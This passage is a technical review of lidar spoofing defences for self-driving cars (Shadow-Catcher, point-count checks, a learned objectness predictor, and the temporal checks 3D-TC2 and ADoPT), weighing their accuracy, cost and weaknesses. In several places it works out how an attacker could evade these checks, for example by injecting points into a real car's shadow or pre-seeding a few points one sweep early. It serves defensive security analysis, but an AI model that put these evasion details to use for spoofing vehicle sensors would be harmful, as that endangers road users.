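The margin on the other side is also thin, since a ghost on open road scores only 0.29. If α were 0.25, the same ghost would score 0.14 and pass. Hau and colleagues publish the threshold but not the α that goes with it, so a builder has to choose α and then find a matching threshold.

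T cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the score is an average, and one point scores the same as a thousand points with the same average weight. An empty region gives zero divided by zero, which the code has to treat as a score of 0. More seriously, a single point can decide the result when a shadow is otherwise empty, as most real shadows are. With an α of 0.5, a lone point is enough to flag a real object if its two fractions add up to 1 or less.

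### Adding points to a real object's shadow

An attacker can make the check classify a real car as a ghost by placing false points in the car's shadow. Hau and colleagues call this an invalidation attack. Hallyburton's version against CARLO needed enough points behind the car to shift a ratio, whereas one well-placed point is enough against Shadow-Catcher's score.

Timing the false pulse is also easier than for a nearby ghost, because the attacker doesn't have to predict the lidar's next shots. A point in a car's shadow lies beyond the car, so an attacker next to the car can produce it by relaying the lidar's pulse after a short delay. The false pulse must be brighter than the car's own echo if the lidar keeps only the strongest return.

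Shadow-Catcher therefore runs a further test on high-scoring objects before deciding whether to reject them, based on how the points in the shadow are grouped. The lidar records a whole stretch of road behind a ghost, but only the points the attacker put there behind a real car under attack.

The software groups the points with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that joins points close together and discards isolated ones. Hau and colleagues set it to require at least six points within 0.2 m. For each shadow, the clustering gives the number of clusters, N, and the average number of points per cluster, ρ. They call ρ a density, although it doesn't involve area.

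On KITTI's lidar, these clusters are probably the rows of the scan. At 8 to 22 m, neighbouring points in a row are 3 to 7 cm apart, but the rows are mostly more than 0.35 m apart, so each row forms its own cluster. The ghost in the table would have up to 19 clusters of about 63 points. This is consistent with an example in *GhostBuster*, where Hau and colleagues show a ghost's shadow with 16 clusters and an attacked car's shadow with one.

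Hau and colleagues computed the two numbers for 2,202 real shadows and 543 ghost shadows. Of the real shadows, 86.2% had no clusters, compared with only 4.4% of the ghost shadows, and 91.7% of the real ones had fewer than five. They trained six kinds of classifier on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They chose a support vector machine that separates the two classes with a curved (second-degree) boundary. It classified 96.5% of the test shadows correctly. Calling every shadow real would have been right about 80% of the time, because there were four times as many real shadows as ghost shadows.

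### How many points the attacker needs

An attacker who knows the classifier would look for the smallest number of false points that makes a real shadow look like a ghost's. If the shadow already contains n₀ points and the attacker adds n, the total limits the combinations of N and ρ that the attacker can reach:

n₀ + n = N·ρ, with n no larger than the point budget

An attacker starting with an empty shadow could arrange 200 points as 10 clusters of 20 or 20 clusters of 10. Hau and colleagues plotted the possible combinations of cluster number and size as a curve for each of five budgets: 20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 points. All five curves stayed on the side of the boundary that the classifier treats as a real object, so Hau and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs 200 points or more. They assumed, in the attacker's favor, that every point could be placed exactly.

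The shape of the classifier's decision boundary affected security much more than accuracy. In *GhostBuster*, Hau and colleagues report that classifiers with straight and curved boundaries were both about 96% accurate, but fooling the curved one took roughly ten times as many points.

The claim of robustness up to 200 points has several weaknesses. It assumes that the shadow starts empty, which is true for 86.2% of real objects. About one real shadow in twelve already had five or more clusters, so an attacker who picks such a target needs to add fewer points. The classifier's training data consisted of ordinary real shadows, not shadows under attack. The robustness result comes from curves drawn over the classifier's decision regions, and an experiment that injected the points and ran the whole check would be stronger evidence. Sato and colleagues have also far exceeded 200 points, so that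 number is no longer a realistic ceiling.

An attacker can also exploit the second test. If a ghost's shadow scores above 0.2 but contains few clusters, Shadow-Catcher concludes that the object is real and under attack. This would probably happen with the 4.4% of ghost shadows that have no clusters. The problem would be worse on a lidar with fewer lasers. On a VLP-16 at the height of KITTI's lidar, only four rows reach the road between 8 and 22 m, so even the shadow of a ghost that blocked nothing would have about four clusters, which is within the range of most real shadows. The classifier would need retraining for such a sensor, and cluster counts might not separate the two classes at all.

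### Results and errors

To test the check, Hau and colleagues took real cars, pedestrians and cyclists from KITTI and reduced each object to at most 200 points within 10°. They inserted one ghost of each type separately into 200 random scenes, 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle, for a total of 600 scenes. They also deleted the real returns behind the false points, as would happen with a lidar that keeps one return per beam.

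With a slab of 0.2 m and a threshold of 0.2, the score flagged 94% of the ghosts and 6.9% of the real objects, and was right for 94% of objects overall. The scenes contained about 2,600 real objects, or four to five each, so the score flagged roughly one real object in every three scenes. The classifier would clear some of these, because it accepts objects whose shadows contain few clusters.

Most of the spoofed objects that the check missed were in places where the lidar had already failed to record the road. Such a gap in the data looks like a shadow even when no object caused it. Hau and colleagues expect better lidars to reduce these cases.

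The real objects that the check flagged had shadows containing points from larger objects behind them. Hau and colleagues consider this less dangerous because the check would still accept the larger object. But this helps little if the vehicle is driving towards both. If it dismisses a car 8 m ahead and accepts a truck 15 m ahead, it will plan as though it had 7 m more room than it does.

Shadow-Catcher is fast. In Python on a six-core desktop processor, it took 3 to 6 ms for a real object and 17 to 21 ms for a ghost. Ghosts take longer because only suspicious shadows go on to the clustering step. Hau and colleagues report a 2.17-times speedup over CARLO, but they compare their worst case with CARLO's slow ratio alone. CARLO seldom needs that ratio, so by each team's own figures the two checks take a similar amount of time. When Xiao and colleagues ran both on the same computer, Shadow-Catcher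 added about 0.03 seconds per point cloud, far less than either of CARLO's ratios.

The accuracy figures are harder to trust because the test used the boxes from KITTI's labels. In a vehicle, the boxes come from a detector, and errors in those boxes shift the shadow region. Cho and colleagues make this objection to every check that depends on boxes, since detectors often draw them loosely, especially around small objects. Hallyburton and colleagues add that Hau's team tuned the settings on the test data.

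Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher from its description and ran it on the output of real detectors. It had only limited success against ordinary spoofed objects close to the vehicle. In tests with spoofed objects placed in line with a real car, it wrongly rejected between 64% and 97% of real objects with most detectors, compared with the 6.9% that Hau's team measured. Xiao and colleagues also found that adding the check with a threshold of 0.2 cut PointPillars' average precision on cars from 72.3 to 50.6 on clean KITTI data.

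Neither result establishes how well the original check works. Xiao's team describes the score as using the points inside the object's box, and if their code does the same, their score measures something different from the original. Hallyburton's team had no source code and no published α, and the example above shows how much α matters. But a box error of half a metre is enough to bring a real object's score to the threshold, so a false alarm rate well above 6.9% is plausible with real detectors. Anyone adopting the check should measure that rate on the boxes their own detector produces. In *GhostBuster*, Hau and colleagues themselves advise against basing driving decisions on the check alone.

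### Why the check stops at 10 metres

On a lidar that keeps one return per beam, false points replace the real returns behind them, so a ghost with enough points casts its own shadow. Hau and colleagues consider an attacker who can inject up to 200 points. At close range, that many points replace only a small share of the road's returns, but the road returns fewer points as distance grows. On an empty KITTI road, they counted about 200 returns from a 2 m by 2 m patch at 15 to 20 m. They limit the check to 10 m, which they call conservative, and accept that a 200-point ghost farther away could have a shadow that looks real.

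However, the attacker only needs to remove the shadow's most heavily weighted road points, by putting the ghost's points on the beams that would have reached them. For the 1.1 m object in the earlier example, with an α of 0.5, placing all 200 points this way lowers the score from 0.29 to about 0.22 at 8 m and 0.21 at 10 m. The detector would still have to report an object from points arranged like that, and a different α would change the numbers. But on this estimate, the 10 m limit leaves almost no margin against an attacker who knows the weights, and Hau and colleagues did not test such a ghost. They also assumed that nobody could make an artificial shadow by other means, such as reflective materials.

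The limit is specific to KITTI's 64-laser lidar. Hau and colleagues expect it to be farther from the sensor with denser lidars, because the attacker would have to block more beams. With sparser lidars it is closer. On a VLP-16, only about 230 beams would reach the road in the shadow of the same object at 8 m, and a 200-point ghost could block nearly all of them.

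## Checking the number of points against distance

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher check for returns from behind the spoofed object. A detector can also count the points on the object itself and compare that count with the number a solid object of the same size would return from the same distance. Sixty points are plausible for a car 40 m away but far too few for one 6 m away.

### How many points to expect

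Take a flat target of width w and height h that faces the lidar at range r. With beams r·Δ apart, it catches about w/(r·Δ_h) columns and h/(r·Δ_v) rows, where Δ_h and Δ_v are the lidar's horizontal and vertical steps in radians. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of points:

N = w·h / (r²·Δ_h·Δ_v)

Doubling the distance to an object cuts the number of lidar points on it to a quarter. KITTI's lidar has angular steps of 0.18° horizontally and 1/3° vertically, which gives about 290 points on the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high at 22.5 m.

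Close to the sensor, the exact angle matters. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), which corrects an orchard robot's point densities for distance, gives the number of columns as

n_h = 1 + (2/Δ_h)·arctan(w / 2r)

The same formula gives the number of rows, which cannot exceed the number of lasers. The added 1 makes the result a maximum, which occurs when beams strike both edges of the target. For a pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 1.75 m tall at 42.5 m, it raises the estimate from 32 points to 44, and leaving it out gives the average.

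### The rule against KITTI's averages

Hau and colleagues counted the points in every labelled box in 7,481 KITTI scenes and averaged the counts by distance. The table compares their averages with two predictions, both scaled from the 5–10 m average and calculated for the middle of each distance band. The "inverse square" prediction uses only the inverse-square rule. The "by laser" prediction is based on the number of beams that would hit a box of fixed size, given that the lower half of KITTI's lasers are 1/2° apart and the upper half 1/3°.

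| Distance | Cars | Inverse square | By laser | Pedestrians | Inverse square | By laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | – | – | 455 | – | – |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 734 | 861 | 207 | 164 | 187 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 375 | 441 | 99 | 84 | 96 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 227 | 267 | 62 | 51 | 58 |
| 25–30 m | 117 | 152 | 179 | 42 | 34 | 39 |
| 35–40 m | 73 | 82 | 96 | 27 | 18 | 21 |
| 40–45 m | 51 | 64 | 75 | 29 | 14 | 16 |
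| 45–50 m | 36 | 51 | 60 | 16 | 11 | 13 |

At three times the distance, the rule predicts a ninth of the points. For cars, it predicts 227 points, and the measured count is 208. For pedestrians, it predicts 51, and the measured count is 62. Laser spacing explains most of the difference for pedestrians. A person at 7.5 m extends down into the area where the lasers are widely spaced, and so returns fewer points than the rule implies. Every prediction scaled from that count is therefore too low. Predictions that account for the spacing are within about 10% of the measurements out to 30 m.

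For cars, the same correction makes the fit worse, so the close match at 20–25 m is partly luck. One likely reason is that a car's points lie on its near face, not at its centre. If distances are measured to the centre of each box, the back of a 4 m car at 7.5 m is only 5.5 m away. Allowing for this lowers the prediction at 20–25 m from 267 to about 190. Distant cars are also more likely to be partly hidden, which lowers their counts, and the averages can't separate the two effects.

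The rule fails below 5 m. It predicts more than 18,000 points for a car at 2.5 m, but the measured average for 0–5 m is 4,858. Most cars in that band are probably near the 5 m end. The lidar's view also ends 24.9° below the horizontal, according to AutonomouStuff's data sheet *HDL-64E S3* (2019). From KITTI's mounting height, the lowest beam therefore reaches the road 3.7 m away and passes over low objects closer than that.

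Individual objects vary much more than the averages. A box of length l and width w, seen at an angle α from directly behind, presents a width of

w·|cos α| + l·|sin α|

A car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide spans 1.8 m when viewed from behind, 4 m from the side and up to 4.4 m at an angle, so the number of lidar points on it can more than double with no change in distance.

The number of points also depends on an object's surface. Black paint and glass return few points, as does polished metal, which can reflect the pulse away from the sensor. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes an attack that uses these effects, placing reflective or absorptive mats to remove returns from the road. Number plates, by contrast, reflect strongly. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2023) suggest in *GACE* that this is why one detector was more reliable on vehicles seen from behind.

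### Turning the rule into a check

The formula is useful for estimates, but a check can count the beams directly:

1. Use the sensor's list of beam angles to find B, the number of beams that meet the box. This takes account of the box's size, distance and viewing angle, and of the laser spacing.
2. Subtract F, the number of those beams that returned from something in front of the box.
3. Count n, the points inside the box, leaving out points at road height.
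4. Calculate s = n/(B − F), and flag the object if s is below the range found for genuine objects of its class.

The second step estimates how much of the object is visible to the lidar. In the three cases from the discussion of CARLO, 2,400 beams meet a car's box at 7 m. The car in full view has 2,050 points, so s is 0.85. The car behind a van has 60 points, but the van blocks 2,250 beams, leaving 150, so s is 60/150, or 0.4. The ghost also has 60 points but nothing in front of it, so s is 60/2,400, or 0.025. Without the second step, the hidden car would also score 0.025, and no threshold could separate it from the ghost.

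The third step, excluding road points, matters just as much. If the 800 road points beneath the ghost counted as part of it, s would rise to 0.36, close to the hidden car's 0.4. With the road points excluded and an illustrative threshold of 0.3, the attacker would need 720 points to pass the check.

This ratio works better for pedestrians than CARLO's f and g do. From 5 to 30 m, the average number of points on a KITTI pedestrian is 50% to 60% of the number of beams that meet a typical pedestrian's box, so one threshold could work for the whole range. But to set that threshold, a builder also needs the spread of s, which means calculating s for each labelled object.

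The check becomes unreliable when few beams can reach the object. If ten beams reach a pedestrian's box and each has an even chance of hitting the person, anything from two to eight points is unremarkable. Such cases are common. Schinagl and colleagues note that about 30% of the labelled pedestrians in the Waymo dataset have fewer than 20 points. A fixed minimum of 20 points would reject all of these pedestrians, so the check should not accept or reject an object when B − F is small.

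This ratio, s, also partly duplicates g, CARLO's share of points behind the box. When nothing stands in front of the box and every beam returns one point, s equals 1 − g. The two differ when beams return nothing, because those beams lower s but don't affect g. The ratio can therefore detect a ghost with only sky behind it, but it is also more likely to mistakenly flag a real black car. On a lidar that records two returns per beam, a ghost can have a full set of points while the real returns behind it remain. In that case, g is the better test.

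An attacker can also make the check reject a real car by removing some of its points. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks, uses measured removal rates of 90% to 100% within a chosen sector. Removing two thirds of the points from the car in full view would lower its s to 0.28, so the check would reject a car that the detector might still have found.

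### Learning the relation from data

Detectors make little use of the point count, partly because many sort the points into small cells called voxels. In *OccAM's Laser* (2022), Schinagl and colleagues' study of which points detectors rely on, a car at 10 m fills only about four times as many voxels as a car at 50 m, although the inverse-square rule gives it 25 times as many points. They add that detectors usually estimate an object's size and the confidence score in separate branches of the network, so the score can't depend directly on the size.

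Some researchers have added this information back to improve ordinary accuracy. The detector in *Point Density-Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) calculates its confidence in a box partly from the box's position and the logarithm of its point count. GACE uses a small network that can follow any detector and rescores each box using its size, distance, viewing angle and point count, together with the boxes around it. The neighbouring boxes help with partly hidden objects, since a pedestrian with few points is more plausible behind another pedestrian.

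Xiao and colleagues built the Local Objectness Predictor, a learned check specifically for ghosts. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, they compared 1,000 real KITTI cars with 1,000 forged ones, plotting points per cubic metre of box against distance. The density of the real cars fell with distance, while that of the forged cars hardly changed. The paper describes the fall as roughly inversely proportional to distance, but Hau's averages fit the inverse square much better. The two groups overlapped where nearby real cars were partly hidden, so Xiao and colleagues trained a network instead of setting a boundary by hand.

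The predictor divides the scene into pillars 1 m square and evaluates each one separately. It receives up to 1,024 points per pillar and seven numbers per point: the three coordinates, two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre, the intensity, and the distance from the lidar. Density is not an input, so the network has to infer it from the arrangement of the points. The distance can be calculated from the coordinates, but Xiao and colleagues report that an early version without it was much less effective.

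For training, they labelled a pillar 1 if it overlapped any annotated object in KITTI and 0 if not. They discarded surplus empty-scene examples to keep the classes roughly balanced, and used a loss function that emphasises difficult cases. Training took 25 to 46 minutes, depending on whether they used PointNet or DGCNN, two standard point-cloud networks. In operation, the check rejects a detected object unless more than a set share of the pillars under its box, usually 50% or 60%, score 1.

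Judging small pieces avoids much of the problem of partly hidden cars. If a van hides most of a car at 7 m, the visible strip still has points about 2 cm apart horizontally. A ghost copied from a car at 40 m has gaps of about 13 cm wherever it appears. But the network's input doesn't include how much of the object is visible, so a ghost copied from a nearby, partly hidden car could have the right spacing. The pillars also include the road, and the network may recognise many ghosts by the road points visible through them, which would partly repeat CARLO's test.

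### Results, cost and an attacker who knows the network

Xiao and colleagues tested the predictor on KITTI with the PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN detectors. They used relocated cars like those of Sun and colleagues, an optimised attack based on that of Cao and colleagues, and, against PointRCNN only, points computed for a 3D-printed roadside object. Each forged object had at most 200 points. In most tests the predictor removed at least 70% of the forged cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% with a similar loss of ordinary accuracy. That comparison is less certain because they used their own versions of CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, which seem to differ from the originals.

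On clean data, the DGCNN version raised the share of PointRCNN's reported cars that were real from 75.0% to 81.5%, because it also removed the detector's ordinary mistakes. Average precision rose from 75.1 to 76.8. These gains are useful, but anyone building a system with this check would also need to know the share of real cars it rejected, which neither figure shows.

Checking every pillar took 1.3 to 1.6 seconds per point cloud, compared with 0.06 seconds for the detector alone. Xiao and colleagues then built a faster version into Apollo 6.0 that checked only the relevant pillars, in parallel, and added 9 ms. In simulated drives, it cut the success rate of the relocated-car attacks from 54% to zero. The self-driving car braked sharply in two of 15 attacked drives without the check and in none with it, but 15 drives are too few to conclude much from that difference.

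In a test of an adaptive attack, the attacker had full access to both networks and optimised the false points to raise the detector's confidence and the predictor's score together. Adding the check reduced the attack's success rate against PointPillars from about 45% to between 13% and 22%, depending on the version. The rate fell from 9% to between 3% and 5% against PointRCNN, and from 13% to about 6% against PV-RCNN.

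The low starting rates show that this was a weak attack on two of the three detectors. Xiao and colleagues did not adapt the relocated cars, because that attack involves no optimisation. But an attacker with a copy of the predictor could try many recorded fragments and keep those that pass. Up to 30% of ordinary ghosts survived in most tests, so the attacker would have many to choose from.

More points would make the attacker's task even easier. For ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues used up to 1,000 points to copy recorded vehicles into new scenes, 15 to 20 m ahead. The copies kept the sparsity that real vehicles show at each range, so they are the kind of data the predictor learned to accept.

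### Whether intensity helps

Echo intensity is of limited use as a check because it depends on the material and angle of the surface as well as on distance. A single car can have both black paint and a bright number plate, so the range of normal values at any given distance is wide.

The attacker can also control the strength of a false pulse. Xiao and colleagues assume the attacker can choose any intensity, and so does *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a lidar chip designed to resist injected pulses. The ghosts in ATLAS have intensities that match their range. Intensity is one of the Local Objectness Predictor's inputs, but Xiao and colleagues report no test without it, so its contribution is unknown. A builder can reasonably include intensity in a learned check to catch careless attacks, but should not reject an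 object on intensity alone.

Brightness may be more useful for checking points in a real car's shadow. If a false pulse has to be stronger than the car's own echo, the point it produces could be much brighter than ordinary road at the same distance, which would be grounds for Shadow-Catcher to ignore it.

Mirrors defeat both the point-count test and the intensity test more thoroughly than a laser does. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), six mirrors produced a dense cluster of points close to the size and shape of a real vehicle. The points come from the lidar's own pulses, which travel the full apparent distance and spread out on the way, so their spacing and strength roughly match those from a real object at that distance.

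## Checking the object against earlier sweeps

A spoofed object can have the right number of points for its distance but be missing from earlier sweeps. Even if a car now 6 m ahead is closing at 30 m/s, it was only 9 m away in the previous sweep, 0.1 s earlier, and in plain view. If that sweep shows bare road out to 9 m, the car is almost certainly spoofed.

A temporal consistency check compares a new sweep with earlier ones, and it has to distinguish spoofed objects from real ones that also appear suddenly. A parked van can hide a pedestrian until the last moment, and a passenger can emerge from inside a parked car. Other objects enter from outside the lidar's field of view. If a forward-facing lidar covers 60° to each side, a car overtaking 3.5 m to the side first appears when it is about 2 m ahead of the sensor.

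### Comparing boxes with a prediction

You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, describe a check called 3D-TC2. Hau and Demetriou also worked on Shadow-Catcher. The new check uses past sweeps to predict what should be on the ground now, and compares the detector's boxes with that prediction:

1. MotionNet, a neural network, takes the past sweeps as seen from above, divided into square ground cells. It predicts which cells will hold a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or nothing of interest at the time of the new sweep.
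2. An ordinary detector draws its boxes in the new sweep.
3. The software projects each box onto the ground and collects the predicted labels of the cells beneath it.
4. The cells vote. If most of them carry the same label as the box, the check accepts the object, and otherwise it flags a ghost.

MotionNet's standard cells are 0.25 m wide, so a car's box covers about 115 of them. At nuScenes's 20 sweeps a second, a real car traveling at 15 m/s moves 0.75 m between sweeps, and MotionNet shifts its vehicle cells by the same distance. If a spoofed car appears on an empty road, MotionNet labels nearly every cell under it as empty ground. The whole check runs at 41 sweeps a second.

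You's team tested 3D-TC2 on 362 nuScenes sweeps, adding a ghost to each one but not to the sweeps before it. The check flagged more than 98% of the ghost cars. Cho and colleagues reused the attack data and report much lower rates for ghost pedestrians, 56.9% with boxes from PointPillars and 47.5% with boxes from SECOND, another detector. Some of those flags were probably accidental, since 3D-TC2 also flagged about a fifth of clean sweeps. The attack data came from only ten 20-second scenes, so many of the sweeps share a background.

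Cell size explains some of the trouble with small objects. A pedestrian's box covers about six cells, and if the detector draws it 0.3 m to one side, half of the votes come from the wrong cells. But this mostly causes false alarms on real pedestrians. A ghost on an empty road has no pedestrian cells beneath it wherever the detector draws the box, so a shifted box shouldn't help it pass the check.

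The detector more likely caused the misses, because 3D-TC2 can't flag an object that has no box. Cho and colleagues say small fake objects are hard to detect and that boxes often fit them badly. The results for ghost cyclists fit this explanation, since the check flagged 95.0% of them with PointPillars as the detector but only 45.8% with SECOND, even though both used the same prediction network. A ghost the detector never reported is less dangerous than one the check accepted, so a builder should count the two separately.

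The test also assumed that no spoofing had occurred earlier, and the instructions for repeating it require that the previous 20 sweeps, or one second of driving, contain no false points. You's team also published longer attacked sequences so that others could try the check on a spoofed object that already appears in earlier sweeps.

### Comparing points with earlier points

Cho and colleagues designed ADoPT to work without boxes. It looks for groups of points in the new sweep that have no counterpart in the old ones, so it can flag a ghost that the detector missed or boxed badly. It has four steps:

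1. Estimate how far each point moved from one sweep to the next. This set of movements is called the scene flow.
2. Use the scene flow to carry the last ten sweeps forward to the time of the new one, and combine them into a single dense point cloud.
3. Add the points of the new sweep, labelling each point as old or new, and group them all with DBSCAN, the clustering method that Shadow-Catcher also uses.
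4. Delete every cluster that contains an old point. Whatever remains consists only of new points and is a suspected ghost.

A builder has to remove the road before clustering, because road points would otherwise join everything standing on the road into one cluster.

The first step is the hardest. A lidar point has no identity that lasts from sweep to sweep, so the software has to find movements that make one sweep fit the next. ADoPT represents them with a small neural network, six layers of 128 units, and fits it afresh to each pair of sweeps in 30 rounds of optimisation. If fl(p) is the estimated movement of point p, the network minimises

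L = α·L_chamfer + β·L_coherence

with α = 1 and β = 2. The Chamfer term measures how badly the moved points of the old sweep F₁ fit the points of the new sweep F₂:

L_chamfer = Σ over p in F₁ of min ‖p + fl(p) − q‖² + Σ over q in F₂ of min ‖p + fl(p) − q‖²

The first sum finds the nearest new point q for each old point, and the second finds the nearest old point for each new one. (Cho and colleagues print the formula without fl(p), but without it the term wouldn't depend on the movement at all.)

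A ghost distorts the second sum. Suppose 200 false points appear 2 m from a parked car. Each is about 2 m from the nearest old point, so together they add 200 × 2² = 800 to the sum. The optimiser can remove most of that by moving a single point from the parked car into the middle of the ghost. The ghost then has an old point in its cluster, and ADoPT deletes the cluster as genuine. The coherence term is meant to prevent this by making the points of one object move together:

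L_coherence = (1/N²) Σ M(pᵢ, pⱼ)·w(pᵢ, pⱼ)·‖fl(pᵢ) − fl(pⱼ)‖²

Here M is 1 if DBSCAN puts two old points in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, N is the number of points in clusters, and w is a weight meant to bind close neighbours more tightly. Cho and colleagues set w to 1 for every pair in their tests.

As printed, the coherence term looks too weak to keep an object's points together. If the parked car has 300 points and N is 10,000, moving one point 2 m away from the rest adds a penalty of only 2 × 299 × 2² / 10,000², or about 0.00002. Even if the code averages the Chamfer term over all the points, the move reduces that term by more than a thousand times as much. The code may scale the terms differently, or the network itself may keep the points together, since a small network tends to give nearby points similar movements. Cho and colleagues show an example in which old points drift towards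 a ghost without the coherence term and stay in place with it. Anyone rebuilding ADoPT should reproduce that example before trusting the weights.

Carrying ten sweeps forward would take far too long if the software refitted every pair of sweeps each time. ADoPT therefore fits only the newest pair and applies the resulting movements to the older sweeps, looking up each movement by position in a 3D grid.

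### ADoPT's results and how to get past it

Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT on nuScenes with two kinds of ghost, each again present in only one sweep. The dense ghosts have up to 200 points and copy the shape of an object. The sparse ghosts have up to 64 points and resemble the relocated cars that Sun and colleagues used against CARLO. The rates below are shares of sweeps.

| Ghost | Smallest cluster | Clustering distance | Clean sweeps flagged | Attacked sweeps flagged |
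|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense car | 17 points | 0.25 m | 4.5% | 97.2% |
| Dense cyclist | 17 points | 0.25 m | 4.5% | 98.3% |
| Dense pedestrian | 17 points | 0.25 m | 4.5% | 95.2% |
| Sparse car | 9 points | 0.75 m | 9.3% | 85.4% |

The pedestrian result is a large improvement on 3D-TC2. But each type of ghost had its own clustering settings, and a vehicle can't know which type to expect. If it ran both settings, it would wrongly flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of clean sweeps, assuming the two sets of clean sweeps were similar. Cho and colleagues also appear to have chosen the settings on the same data they report, by taking the pair closest to perfect detection with no false alarms, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse.

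The lower rate for sparse cars matters less than it seems, because those ghosts fooled a detector in fewer than 21% of attempts.

ADoPT flags a sweep if a score based on the remaining clusters exceeds 15. The average score was 4.31 for clean sweeps and 35.34 for attacked ones. The Chamfer distance between old and new points separated the two far less clearly (0.11 for clean sweeps and 0.13 for attacked ones). Cho and colleagues give no formula for the score, so anyone implementing the check would have to define one and find a new threshold.

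Run time is a serious obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds on a server with an RTX 2080 graphics card, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 29 m in that time. Merging nearby points beforehand cut the run time to 0.7 seconds, or about 10 m of travel, but kept only about 87% of the original accuracy. For a ghost 6 m ahead, either version would finish after the car had started to brake. A newer graphics card would help, but the full check needs to be at least 20 times faster to keep up with ten sweeps a second.

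Most of the missed ghosts touched a real object. DBSCAN put the two in one cluster, and ADoPT deleted it because it contained old points. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless because there is a real obstacle there. That is true if the ghost sits behind a parked car, but less so if it extends from the side of the car into the lane, where it can make the vehicle stop for an obstacle it could otherwise have passed easily.

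The rule about old points also has a weakness that Cho and colleagues did not test. Because one old point is enough to clear a whole cluster, an attacker could inject five false points in one sweep, too few to form a cluster, and the complete ghost in the next. ADoPT would carry the five points forward, find them among the ghost's points and treat the ghost as an object that was present in the earlier sweep. A better rule would require most of a cluster's points to have old neighbours, though it would also flag more real objects that have only partly come into view.

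For ghosts that last longer than one sweep, Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the false points as soon as ADoPT finds them, so that they stay out of the history. This works only until ADoPT first misses a ghost, and it would never delete the five points in the example. Zhang and colleagues keep each ghost in their ATLAS benchmark in place for 32 sweeps.

### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

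Neither 3D-TC2 nor ADoPT has a separate test for objects that have just come into view. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the earlier sweeps contain no points from the person, so MotionNet predicts empty ground and ADoPT flags the cluster of new points. ADoPT's history of ten sweeps covers one second, so it helps only if the lidar picked up the object at some point during that second.

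The clustering settings may have kept such false alarms rare on nuScenes. The rows of its 32-laser lidar are about 1.3° apart, or 23 cm at 10 m. Beyond roughly that distance, no point on a real pedestrian has 17 points within 0.25 m of it, so the pedestrian can't form a cluster in one sweep. With the same settings on a 64-laser lidar, real pedestrians would form clusters much farther away, and each one who stepped into view would look like a spoofed object.

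The pedestrian differs from a ghost in whether the lidar had previously seen the space as empty. Suppose a van is parked on the right, with its side 2 m from the lidar's straight path and its front end 15 m ahead. At 16 m ahead, the line of sight past the van's front corner is 2 × 16/15 = 2.13 m to the right of the path. The van hides anyone standing just in front of it and farther to the right than that.

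A person walking out of hidden space at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between sweeps, so their leading edge is at most 15 cm from that space when the lidar first records them. A ghost pedestrian 0.6 m wide in the middle of the vehicle's path has its leading edge 2.4 m from hidden space. A real person would have had to move at 24 m/s since the previous sweep to get there.

| What appears 16 m ahead | Leading edge beyond the line of sight | Speed needed | Result with a limit of 5 m/s |
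|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walking out | up to 0.15 m | 1.5 m/s | Newly visible |
| Child running out | up to 0.4 m | 4 m/s | Newly visible |
| Ghost in the middle of the path | 2.4 m | 24 m/s | Ghost |
| Ghost with half its width showing | 0.3 m | 3 m/s | Newly visible |

A pedestrian can pass the test without moving. A person standing still 1 m in front of the van and 2.2 m to the right of the path comes into view when the lidar is 10 m from the van's front end, because the lidar's vehicle has moved. The person appears in space that was hidden from the lidar in every earlier sweep, so the detection doesn't conflict with the record.

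An attacker can still start the ghost at the edge of the van's shadow, as in the table's last row. But the ghost then has to move into the vehicle's path at a believable speed. At 5 m/s, this takes about half a second, so the attacker has to keep the ghost convincing for five sweeps instead of one.

### Keeping a record of hidden space

*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* gives a compact way to keep such a record. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) describes a planner that slows a vehicle near places where something could be hiding, and the same calculation works in reverse for a ghost. Divide the ground into cells. Let F_k be the cells seen to be empty in sweep k, and H_k the cells that could contain something unseen. At the start, H₀ is everything outside F₀. After each sweep,

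H_k = R(H_(k−1)) \ F_k

where R expands the hidden region by the distance an object could travel between sweeps, and the backslash removes the cells now seen to be empty. When an object without a history appears in sweep k, the check looks at the cells beneath it. If they all lie in R(H_(k−1)), the object could have come from hidden space. If not, it should have been visible a sweep earlier.

Cells that contain lidar points are not empty, so they stay in H even if the detector drew no box there. This helps because a detector may need several sweeps to recognise a half-visible pedestrian, who may be 0.6 m out from the van by then. In a check based on boxes, the pedestrian would appear to have jumped that far. A check based on empty space avoids this error because the cells containing the pedestrian's earlier points are still in H.

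For vehicles, a limit on maximum speed alone allows too much movement. At 30 m/s, R would expand the hidden region by 3 m per sweep in every direction, which would let a car slide sideways out of a gap between parked vans. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) uses a stricter rule to work out where unseen road users could be. A hidden car or pedestrian counts as possible only if a path leads back through the earlier sweeps without crossing space seen to be empty. A car's path must also stay on the road and within limits on speed, turning rate and sideways acceleration.

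Tan and colleagues tested this on eight scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Lengthening the memory from one earlier sweep to 20 removed 18.12% of the possible hidden vehicles and 21.67% of the possible hidden pedestrians. For a ghost check, this suggests that the most recent sweeps provide most of the useful information and that about four fifths of the hiding places remain after two seconds of memory. However, eight scenes is a small sample, and the team worked out what was visible from the outlines of recorded road users rather than from actual lidar beams.

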